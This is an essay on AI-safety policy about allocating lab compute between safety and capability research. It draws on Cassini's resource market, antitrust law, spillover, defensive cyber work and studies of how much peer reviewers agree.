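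After an expert review confirmed that the plan was feasible, the managers signed a contract with the lead scientist of each instrument. They then gave away the whole reserve, about 15% of the resources. Each lead scientist received a budget of dollars per year, kilograms, watts and kilobits per second. An instrument would fly if its team delivered it on time and within the team's holdings. Teams that needed more resources had to get them from other teams.

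Teams posted offers on an electronic system that everyone could see. Some trades were simple swaps. In others, one team gave mass to a second, which gave money to a third, which gave power back to the first. Software and a human broker helped find these chains. Teams could also lend money they didn't need until later and earn interest on it. Three senior managers could veto a trade, but nobody could appeal a trade after it was made.

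Wessen and Porter report that the instruments' total cost grew by less than 1% over the original estimates and their total mass fell by 7%. All 12 instruments on the orbiter flew, as did six more on the Huygens probe it carried. Such results are very unusual. In *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance*, Kosmann (2017) found that 26 sets of instruments for NASA science missions cost an average of 74% more than their initial allocations. Terra, an Earth-observing satellite, also let its teams trade and had almost no growth in cost or mass.

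Cassini's starting figure included its reserve and the other missions' figures may not have, which would make Cassini look somewhat better by comparison. But if each of the others had included a 15% reserve, their average overrun would still have been about 51% (1.74 ÷ 1.15 = 1.51), so the reserve doesn't explain much of the difference. The contracts might explain more, because a team that knew it would fly if it stayed within budget, and that no manager would rescue it, had good reason to be careful. With only two missions, nobody can separate the effect of trading from that of the contracts.

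NASA also considered a market for antenna time on the Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft. Antenna time resembles compute much more than mass does, because unused antenna hours, like unused compute, are lost. NASA didn't adopt the market. Wessen and Porter say that people could see how it would work but thought the consequences of failure were too great.

Safety teams inside one lab could trade compute quite easily. Suppose an interpretability team has 200,000 GPU-hours in January, but the model it wants to study won't finish training until March. An evaluation team needs extra chips now, before a release. The interpretability team lends its January hours and gets 220,000 back in March. If it couldn't trade, it would probably run something pointless in January so as not to look as if it had asked for too much. Unused hours expire, so both teams have a strong reason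 to trade.

The managers would have to define what people were trading, because not all hours of compute are equally valuable. An hour is worth more on a cluster with fast links than on scattered chips, and more if it is guaranteed than if someone can interrupt it. Matson's main lesson from Cassini was that uncertainty about the goods or the rules makes the system fail. Ledyard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from laboratory experiments, in which different exchange rules produced different results.

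Capability teams should stay out of this market, or at least shouldn't be able to buy safety hours outright. They can offer more than other buyers, including engineers and early access to new models, and a short-handed safety team might well sell them its hours. The safety share would then shrink even though every trade was voluntary. Lending spare hours to a capability team for a week would do less damage if the team had to return more hours than it borrowed, but it would also let that team get around the capability cap.

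Trading between companies is harder to defend. Suppose two labs each have a million GPU-hours a day and must by law use at least 25% for safety. One could pay the other to do 100,000 of its 250,000 hours of safety work. The total would stay at 500,000, and the lab that was better at safety work would do more of it. Pollution markets work this way, and they make sense for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Some safety research helps everyone once a lab publishes it, but testing a particular model for deception protects people only from that model, and the lab that paid to do less might be the one whose models most needed testing. A law could allow trading for published general research and require every company to do its own testing. Even then, there are so few frontier labs that there might be only two or three serious buyers and sellers, too few for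 a working market.

Trading also can't settle how large the safety share should be. Before the first trade on Cassini, somebody had to decide how many kilograms each instrument got, and Wessen and Porter acknowledge there is no perfect way to divide the initial budgets. They argue that it is still better to dispute the division once, at the beginning, than with every new request.

### What the law allows

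A company can give safety research 25% of its compute without anyone's permission, but agreeing on a figure with competitors raises legal problems. American antitrust law prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one. A shared capability cap is therefore legally riskier than a shared safety minimum, which companies could meet by buying more chips, without slowing capabilities work.

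On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). To win, the subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and executives can independently say similar things in public without making one. But even a weak suit can make company lawyers nervous about letting safety teams compare their compute budgets with a competitor's.

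Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Altman is right about work inside a single company, but a common safety share is different because each company would want to know that its competitors were making the same sacrifice. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of them opposed a formal one but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies send their compute figures to an independent body that publishes only totals, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement to cap capability research.

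A statute would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey the same legal minimum haven't conspired. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. None has become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

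| Proposal | How it differs from the other two |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards, though the regulator could still block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would affect compute only indirectly. A company that expected the regulator to reject its model might spend more on safety, but it could also keep training stronger models for its own use. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, but even a limit on how fast capabilities grow would let each company decide how to use the freed chips, and it could use all of them to serve customers. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If Congress wants a share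 of compute reserved for safety, it will probably have to write that into the law.

The president might not have to wait for Congress, because the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading could allow the government to take over so much compute that private frontier training would effectively stop. But people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Even if it did, an emergency power would be poorly suited to dividing research compute, because the government could use it to seize chips far more easily than to make sure that somebody ran good experiments on them.

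American states could also decide how the compute is used. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals, and none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. A state with several frontier labs could require a safety share before the federal government did, though the companies could threaten to move their staff or chips elsewhere.

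### Simple quotas or case-by-case judgement?

The AI Futures Project considers compute quotas harder to abuse than risk assessments, partly because corruption is easier to catch. If an official is bribed to ignore a company's compute use, other people can check the figure, but an official bribed to call a model safe can say it was an honest judgement.

This is a strong argument, but a uniform quota can still hurt some companies more than others. A 15% cap on capability research would take 49 percentage points from a company that uses 64% of its compute for that research, but only 15 from one that uses 30% because it mainly serves customers. An official who knew both companies' accounts could choose a cap, or a size threshold for applying it, that mostly hurt the company whose chief executive had criticised the president. However, the official would have to do this in public, through a rule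 that also bound the president's friends.

The AI Futures Project's own plan still leaves room for discretion. Companies would have to publish their safety research, but researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold particular results, and regulators would have to judge when to raise the safety minimum. Companies would have good reason to lobby over both decisions. The plan would be better if auditors had to publish every exception after a delay, with reasons, so that outsiders could see whether one company got more of them than the others.

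How much discretion decision-makers get should depend largely on how much money is at stake in each decision. Permission to train or release a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to a company, which makes the official who grants it an obvious target for pressure. A decision about one safety experiment might involve 400 GPU-hours, or about $1,200 at $3 an hour, and hardly anyone would bribe a reviewer over that amount. So a fixed rule makes the most sense for the size of the safety share and the capability cap, while experts can safely use their judgement on ordinary projects. A full-scale pretraining run is an exception, because it could take hundreds of millions of GPU-hours and produce a frontier model as a by-product. It should need approval from more than just the people who approve small experiments.

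## What counts as safety or defensive work?

A safety minimum and a capability cap both require someone to decide which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, but a lot of AI research is both. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it safer, easier to sell, and better at long research tasks, including research on how to build stronger models. The same GPU-hours produce all three effects, so the work is hard to classify even if everyone involved is honest about what they are doing.

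Spillover is capability progress that results from work done as safety research. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of a textbook on AI safety, warns researchers that they may cause spillover unintentionally and recommends work that advances safety more than capability.

### Three hard cases

Training from human feedback is probably the best-known example of spillover. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, showed in 2017 that this could teach an AI goals that are hard to write down. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter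 model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

For the largest model, the feedback stage took only 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's original training. The new models did slightly worse on some standard language tests, so the method arguably only made existing abilities easier to use. A capability cap should count this kind of training anyway, whatever its purpose, because usable abilities are the ones that earn money and speed up research.

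Interpretability is easier to classify because studying the inside of a finished model doesn't change it. Any spillover into capabilities comes later, when somebody uses the findings to build a better model. For example, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) borrowed small test tasks from interpretability research to find out why a competitor to the transformer, the design behind most large language models, was worse at language. They then designed an improved version. A lab could do the same in private. If its researchers find an internal signal of a model's uncertainty about a fact, they can use it to detect when the model presents a guess as fact, or to train a product that makes fewer mistakes. The study should count as safety research and the product training as capability research.

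Automated safety research is the hardest case to classify because the tools are so general. An AI agent that can plan and run alignment experiments can also plan and run experiments on making training cheaper. The results can also serve both safety and capabilities. The methods Anthropic's agents looked for in the April 2026 trial might help people supervise AI smarter than themselves, but they might also help a company get better performance from its next model.

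*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capability work has clearer feedback signals and relies more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thinking and a very uncertain model, but the reasoning is plausible. If the forecast is right, a lab that builds a better research agent for its safety team will probably speed up its capability teams even more, unless it keeps the agent from them. So training a better agent should count as capability research even when it is meant for a safety team, and running an existing agent on a safety question should count as safety research.

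The same problem arises when a rule restricts models instead of chips. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, any project that counts as safety research gets the newest model as an assistant immediately. Lifland (2026) predicts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that such a wait, maintained throughout the takeoff period, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A broad definition of safety could easily eliminate such a short delay. Lifland quotes Amodei's remark that using AI to improve AI is "a broad spectrum of activities", from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human help. Amodei wants a principled line between those extremes, and defining safety research requires one too.

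### Can benchmarks tell the two apart?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tries to answer part of this question using dozens of models' scores on capability and safety benchmarks. It reduces each model's capability scores to a single number, the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models, and then calculates how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlate with that number.

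*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. More capable models mostly scored higher on TruthfulQA, for example, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A company could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher score as progress on safety, which the paper called safetywashing. But on some others, such as a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. The paper recommended that safety research pursue goals that can be empirically separated from general capability.

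This was a useful warning about benchmarks, but an auditor can't use it to classify a project. A correlation across models shows what a test measures, not what would happen if a particular team spent 10,000 GPU-hours trying to make a model more truthful. That work might improve truthfulness and nothing else. A project can also have a large spillover into capabilities even if its own benchmark doesn't correlate with them.

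Since then, the argument has moved from test scores to rules about companies. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects a kind of safetywashing if regulators let companies proceed whenever they can argue convincingly that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decisions would rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy pressure to continue. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A legal category of safety research could also become such a stamp, particularly if companies help define it.

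### Two definitions of capability work

Westover and Sheffield want three things from a definition of "capabilities activities". Limiting those activities should substantially slow AI progress. The limit should still have that effect when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid it. And experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

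The simplest definition that passes all three tests counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield think a more complicated definition may be worthwhile, because it lets a company use its remaining compute for safety and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capability total. If auditors found these exemptions too hard to apply, regulators could drop either or both.

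They would much rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss one that speeds up AI. Suppose capability research is capped at 15% of a lab's compute, and progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model. If an auditor mistakes safety work that uses 5% of the lab's compute for capability research, and the lab continues that work, only 10% is left for real capability research, which then goes 18% slower. If the auditor instead mistakes capability research of that size for safety work, the lab can use 20% for capability research, which then goes 15% faster than the cap is meant to allow. The two errors are similar in size, but a company will appeal against the first, while nobody in management has a reason to report the second, so regulators should expect errors of the second kind to accumulate.

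Westover and Sheffield also think it hardly matters how a definition treats work that uses very little compute. This is sensible for an auditor with thousands of jobs to classify, but small jobs can have large effects. In 2022, training on human feedback made a model far more useful with under 2% of the compute used for its original training. Companies now use much more compute for training with rewards, so an auditor would be less likely to overlook it today, but could still miss a new method that achieves a lot with little compute.

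Dean and Larsen's rule is blunter, since it applies to work with any positive effect on capabilities. It covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes.

The rule is hard to apply because it depends on an experiment's effects, which nobody knows before running it. Westover and Sheffield's third test partly avoids this problem because experts have to agree on the kind of activity, not on its usefulness. Dean and Larsen also define the threshold inconsistently. They count "any" positive effect as capability research but describe the other category as research with "minimal" capability effects, so a project with a tiny effect fits both. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording isn't very important as long as companies can't use exempt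 compute in a way that advances capabilities a lot.

That last condition is a better rule than the official one. Almost any successful research on language models could help people build stronger ones. If even a slight effect on capabilities disqualified a project as safety work, most interpretability research would have to compete with training runs for compute under the cap, and it would usually lose. Research on human feedback would still get compute because it helps to sell the product. The strictest definition would therefore most harm safety research that has no commercial value, which needs protection most.

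If only large effects counted, some disputed cases would have fairly clear answers:

| Work | Why people might disagree | Sensible label |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a full-size model without stories about deceptive AI | The purpose is safety, but the result is a frontier model | Capability, unless the company gives up any other use of the model |
| Training a small copy to deceive, to see whether a test catches it | It involves training | Safety |
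| Making a product invent fewer facts | Users are safer and happier | Capability |
| Measuring how well a model does AI research | It warns regulators but also gives developers a target | Safety, if nobody trains on the test |
| Making a monitoring model cheaper to run | The same trick makes products cheaper to run | Capability, if the trick works on the main models |

The fourth row also raises the question of how much evaluation should count toward a company's safety share. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) separates safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from risk evaluation, the ability to track how dangerous development is. The definition of safety research used here includes both. But a company that used its whole safety share for testing might learn that its models were dangerous and have no compute left to fix them. A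 law could prevent this by limiting how much of the minimum a company may meet with routine pre-release tests.

Monitoring needs a separate label. Suppose AI agents are doing capability research and a second model checks their work. If the checking counts as capability research, a company with a 15% cap can do more research by checking less. But if it counts towards the safety minimum, the company gets closer to that minimum by running more capability agents. Dean and Larsen would log monitoring as a separate type of work, linked to the job it checks. A rule could then exclude monitoring from both totals and require a set amount of it for each hour of agent work.

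Work that doesn't count toward the capability total isn't necessarily safety research. A team that adapts a chatbot for accountants may be doing narrow product development, which does little for capabilities or safety. A law that caps capabilities work has to define that work, and if it also sets a safety minimum, it has to define safety research separately. The second definition is more dangerous to get wrong, because a company that can count ordinary product work as safety research can meet its whole minimum without doing any safety research.

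### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could draw this boundary, because a company knows far more about its own research than the regulator does and most projects will probably mix safety and capabilities work. Under the Project's proposal, auditors would mainly check that companies publish the code and results from the minimum compute they must spend on safety. This would discourage companies from using that compute for capabilities research, since they would fund the work alone and share the gains with all their competitors.

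Suppose an experiment costs $10 million in compute and would win a lab $25 million of business from its rivals if the result stayed secret. If the lab has to publish, its rivals soon catch up and the lab wins perhaps $2 million, so the experiment is no longer worth running. Publication also makes serious violations easy to notice, since competitors have a strong incentive to read each other's code.

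The argument is weaker when the law forces the company to use the compute for published research. The company then spends the $10 million either way, and chooses between a published safety experiment that earns nothing and a published capability experiment that earns $2 million. Some improvements also help every company at once. For example, a method that halves the cost of running models saves its inventor just as much money after rivals copy it. Publication removes most of the reward for capability research, but the rest could still matter when the compute is effectively free.

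Publication also spreads any capability progress. If a safety experiment reveals a better way to train models, every lab can use it within weeks, whereas a secret discovery would help only one. This makes the race between companies less intense but may speed up the whole field, so regulators would still need to monitor capabilities before raising the published share.

The most serious objection to publishing under an international agreement is that a country secretly training a powerful model in violation of it could use everything that honest companies published. Companies could reduce this danger by publishing their methods but guarding their models and most valuable data. Alternatively, approved researchers and auditors could study everything in an isolated facility and release only the findings relevant to safety. This would protect more secrets, but the public would have to trust a small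 group's account. Governments could also allow more of the permitted progress to come from extra chips instead of better algorithms, because chips are much easier to guard than ideas. But extra chips would make a renewed race faster if the agreement collapsed.

Publication could also make the research less relevant. A company that has to publish all its code may run safety experiments on an old or simplified system that nobody uses, so as not to reveal how its best model works. The AI Futures Project would therefore approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. For anything else that researchers asked to withhold, auditors would see the complete records and check that companies weren't hiding capability progress. This still requires some classification, but only of disputed passages, which is a much smaller job than classifying every project.

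Free-riding is the third difficulty. If every safety result is public, each company would like its competitors to pay for the research. A legal minimum stops a company from spending nothing, but it can't make the company try hard, and the company might assign its least promising staff to use up the required hours. Supporters of open research have suggested large public subsidies for alignment, or temporary patents that let the inventor of a safety technique deploy more capable models than its competitors for a while. The subsidies seem better, because a patent would reward safety research with permission to take more risk and could leave competitors' models less safe until it expired.

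The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative to its own plan. Auditors would check that a company used its safety compute for safety research and estimate how much it could gain by putting any capability insights into its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the safety minimum based on the size of this spillover. This would keep secrets from covert projects and let researchers work on production systems, but it relies heavily on the auditors' judgement. A mixed system might work best, with publication as the default and private research allowed only after auditors had examined its likely spillover.

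The two approaches could also work together under a waiting period. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might be banned from doing AI safety research anywhere except on their published compute. If new models were exempt from the wait only on those chips, a capability team that called its project safety research would have to publish its findings to get early access.

### What does it cost not to know the spillover?

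How much a slowdown achieves depends heavily on the size of the spillover. The AI Futures Project assumes that 5% of compute for capability research would have the effect of 10%, which implies that a fifth of the 25% safety share spills over into capabilities. If two fifths spilled over instead, the company would progress as if it had 15%. Under the square-root rule, that is 73% faster than with no spillover. Nobody has measured how large the spillover actually is.

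Gan asks what happens when a regulator has to commit to a fixed division of compute before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible cases, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its findings carry over to stronger models, and whether it also advances capabilities, among other things. The regulator's rule has to stay within the limits on lost services and delay in every case. For each case, Gan calculates the rule's regret, which is the difference between the chance of catastrophe under that rule and the chance under the rule an informed regulator would have chosen. The regulator picks the rule whose worst regret is smallest.

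With the baseline limit on lost services, regret never exceeds 0.15 percentage points in the ten cases without spillover. With spillover, it reaches 5.90 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end of the takeoff period. The worst regret would fall to zero if the regulator could find out in advance whether there was spillover, but would stay at 5.90 if the regulator could find out only whether safety research was unproductive. When Gan varied the model's other assumptions, spillover accounted for 7.2 to 10.7 points of regret, and the remaining uncertainties for at most 1.13.

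Safety research can still be worthwhile when it spills over into capabilities, but the spillover makes a rule's effects harder to predict. Without spillover, the regulator knows exactly how much a rule will delay progress and what customers will lose, however productive the safety research turns out to be. The same few rules therefore keep losses acceptable in every case, and their ranking hardly changes. With spillover, safety compute also advances capabilities, so the delay is shorter and customers lose less than expected. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research. One who didn't would have to plan for the larger loss and would require too little.

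Gan's comparison assumes that regulators can learn about spillover perfectly and at no cost, which they can't. It also covers a limited set of scenarios, none of which treats safety research as nearly useless. A rule can also have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. When safety research is weak, transfers badly to stronger models and has spillovers, the chosen rule leaves a 98% chance of catastrophe, and its regret is low because no rule within the budget does much better.

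Still, the result is a good reason to measure spillovers before arguing about the perfect definition. Auditors could ask independent engineers whether any findings from a sample of finished safety projects would improve a frontier model. A lab could also apply the findings to a small model and see whether it learned faster. These tests would miss ideas that become useful years later, but regulators could use even a rough estimate to judge whether spillovers were closer to a twentieth of the safety share or to half of it.

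### Where should defensive work get its compute?

Defensive work can protect hospitals, power grids and everyone else from attack even if the models get no safer. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months.

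Such a head start is valuable because, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, frontier models can now find critical software flaws on a large scale, and attackers can use this ability as well as defenders trying to secure important systems. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders benefit somewhat from better exploitation, because a working attack proves that a flaw is serious. But they mostly need to find and fix flaws, so a model that improves mainly at exploitation may help attackers more.

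An auditor can't identify defensive work by watching the model, because attackers and defenders both search the code for flaws and check that they are real. Their work differs only afterward, when the defender writes a fix and the attacker breaks in. A workable definition would have to cover how the project is set up. The software's owner should have agreed to the search, or its maintainers should receive the findings first, and the project should include help with repairs. Otherwise, more compute could make things worse. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in a program whose volunteers can fix 50 a month, repairs will take 20 months, and anyone who steals the list during that time can exploit the flaws that remain.

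Training a model to get better at finding flaws is capability research, even when the intent is defensive, because the improved model can also be used to attack. Running an existing model on a defender's code adds no new ability as long as the company doesn't train on the results, although companies would be very tempted to train on records of successful attacks. The AI Futures Project would bar companies from training on customer data at all.

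Defensive work shouldn't come out of the safety share. There is always more code to scan, and customers will pay for it, so a company could use its entire safety minimum to check other people's software and never find out whether its own models were deceiving it. Most defensive work fits much better under external inference. An organisation in a programme like Glasswing runs the company's model on its own systems, much as any other customer would, and large firms can afford this. A slowdown that moves chips to customers automatically provides compute for this work.

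Many important programs, however, depend on volunteers with no budget, and an urgent flaw can't wait until a customer's contract ends. A small reserve of compute would cover both cases. For a company with a million chips, 1% of all compute is about 88 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 20 emergencies a month that each use 5,000 chips for three days. Emergencies would rarely be that frequent, so most of the hours could go to free scans and repairs of widely used open-source software. Safety researchers could borrow whatever was left for experiments that can stop at short notice. The reserve should come from the compute that a cap frees for customers, who would benefit from the repairs because they run much of their business on that software.

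The reserve would also need a rule about which models it may use. During a slowdown, the newest model might be under a waiting period or too dangerous to release, which is when defenders would most want it. Giving a few vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, seems reasonable if the company keeps the model on its own servers and records what each organisation does with it. Each extra organisation increases the chance that somebody misuses the access or loses a password, so the list should start with the groups that maintain the most widely used software and grow only as fast as its members can fix the flaws the model finds.

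## How would proposals be judged, and how reliable are the judgements?

A definition of safety research only determines which projects may apply for compute. If those projects need more GPU-hours than the safety share provides, reviewers have to pick the best. Studies of reviewing in several fields suggest that reviewers would reject weak proposals fairly reliably but would struggle to choose among good ones.

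### What would reviewers look for?

The criteria already used to judge research proposals are a reasonable place to start. Reviewers at the Spallation Neutron Source, an Oak Ridge facility where scientists study materials with neutron beams, consider scientific merit, feasibility and potential impact, according to *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* lists the five criteria that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, used in 2016: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. A safety panel would care less about innovation and more about whether an experiment was worth the compute.

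| Criterion | What reviewers would ask |
|---|---|
| Expected reduction in risk | If the project works, which failure becomes less likely, and by how much? |
| Need for compute at this scale | Would a smaller model, or a tenth of the GPU-hours, answer the same question? |
| Feasibility | Does the team have the people, code and model access to finish? |
| Spillover | Could the results make frontier models more capable? |
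| Speed | Will the answer arrive before developers have to act on it? |

Adding up five scores would be a mistake, because a quick and very feasible project could then make up for dangerous spillover. It would be better to make the last four criteria tests that every proposal has to pass, and to rank the survivors by how much they would reduce risk for their compute:

(chance of success × reduction in risk) ÷ GPU-hours

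Suppose one team wants 100,000 GPU-hours for an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and another wants a million for one with a 10% chance. To be equally worthwhile, the second experiment would have to reduce risk 50 times as much if it succeeded. Reviewers can probably estimate the chance of success and the GPU-hours well enough. But they could easily disagree by more than a factor of 50 about the reduction in risk.

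Proposals for telescope time are easier to judge than proposals for compute. Astronomers mostly agree on which questions are open, can tell whether a measurement is precise enough to answer one, and can count the papers and citations that follow. Even so, *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) warns that there is no objectively correct ranking of telescope proposals.

Alignment researchers have much less evidence for judging proposals. People haven't lost control of AI, so nobody can look back and see which projects made that less likely. Researchers also disagree about what would cause a loss of control. Someone who expects models to hide their intentions will value interpretability, while someone who expects companies to be careless will want cheap monitoring that those companies might use. A result on today's models may not hold for the next ones, and scores on many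 safety benchmarks mostly follow general capability.

Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, assumes that every telescope proposal has a true grade, which is the average that a very large number of referees would give it. The assumption is useful for studying how much referees disagree, but it fits alignment badly. If half the referees consider a project essential and the other half consider it useless, the average is a view that none of them holds. Patat also admits that merit changes over time. A request to measure the positions of stars during a solar eclipse would have ranked very high in 1916, when it could test general relativity, but would rank poorly now. An alignment experiment could also go out of date, within one generation of models.

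### How often do reviewers agree?

Patat examined 14,891 proposals that the European Southern Observatory (ESO) received over eight years. Panels usually had six referees, who independently graded the proposals from 1 to 5 before they met. When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the same panel did so 34% of the time, compared with 25% if they had graded at random. The second referee put it in the bottom quarter about 18% of the time.

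Groups of referees agree with each other more than individual referees do. Patat split the six-person panels into groups of three and found that the top quarters of two such groups overlapped by 43%. ESO hadn't given the same proposals to two full panels, so Patat used a model to estimate how much two panels would agree. The model treats each grade as the true grade plus random error. To match the real disagreement, the errors had to vary 1.7 times as much as the true grades. In this model, the top quarters of two six-person panels overlap by about 55%. With 20 referees on each panel they overlap by 70%, and even with 100 they overlap by only 86%.

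In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tested how consistent its reviewing was by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

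| Who made the two selections | Share selected | Overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ESO referees | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| Two groups of three ESO referees | 25% | 43% | 25% |
| Two groups of three ESO referees | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Two NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 26% | 51% | 26% |
| Two NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 23% | 49% | 23% |
| The same, counting only papers chosen for talks or spotlights | 3% | 11% | 3% |

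The overlap shrinks as the selection gets stricter. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, with three papers on both lists. Reviewers for the Webb telescope accept about 9% of proposals, so a second set of reviewers would probably choose well under half of the projects the first set chose.

The most pessimistic result comes from medicine. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement on their quality. Pier explains in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers were consistent but turned weaknesses into scores differently, so one might take off a point for each weakness and another half a point.

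Pier and colleagues' result is about choosing between good and excellent proposals, which is what a panel has to do when compute is scarce. It doesn't prove that grant review as a whole is a lottery, though people often cite it as proof. The NIH had eventually funded all the applications in the study, some of them after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, so the reviewers never saw a really bad one. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several other studies also covered only the best applications, and that reliability reaches about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when researchers include the full range of applications.

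Discussion helps less than it seems to. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement in the same team's simulated panels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.08 for reviewers working alone and rose to 0.67 within a panel after its members had talked. But between panels it was −0.05, because each panel had reached a consensus that the others didn't share.

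Reviewers judge weak proposals much more reliably than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 NeurIPS papers for seven years and found no significant relation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers there was a significant relation, and those with low scores generally had less impact. More encouragingly, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* found very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and training networks. But most of those proposals got high scores, and reviewers can give similar scores while ranking the proposals differently.

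A safety panel would therefore make better decisions if it had more compute to give out. In Patat's model, two six-person panels agree on 55% of their choices if each funds a quarter of the proposals, and on 71% if each funds half. Much of that improvement would occur even if the panels chose at random, since random choices would overlap by 50% when half are funded, but fewer good projects would lose out through bad luck. The cut-off would also fall in the middle of the ranking, where referees can barely order the proposals. Those proposals probably differ less in value, so mistakes there matter less.

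Adding reviewers is the other obvious remedy. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting with a dataset of 134,991. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, r, it was between 0.18 and 0.29. The reliability of an average of k reviews is

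k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.29, a panel of eight reviewers has a reliability of 0.77, just above the usual 0.75 standard for good reliability. With r at 0.18, 14 reviewers are needed to meet that standard. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' stable habits, so dropping a few eccentric reviewers wouldn't help much. Subject specialists disagreed more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small gains from clearer criteria.

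Ding and colleagues estimate that a review costs about $55. At that rate, fourteen reviews would cost $770, more than half the price of a 400-GPU-hour experiment. But even a hundred reviewers would cost little compared with a full-scale pretraining run, which could use a billion dollars of compute.

Reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A safety panel that only invites reviewers to flag dangerous spillover will probably miss a lot of it. Every reviewer should have to say whether each proposal risks dangerous spillover, and one well-argued yes should be enough to send the proposal to a specialist.

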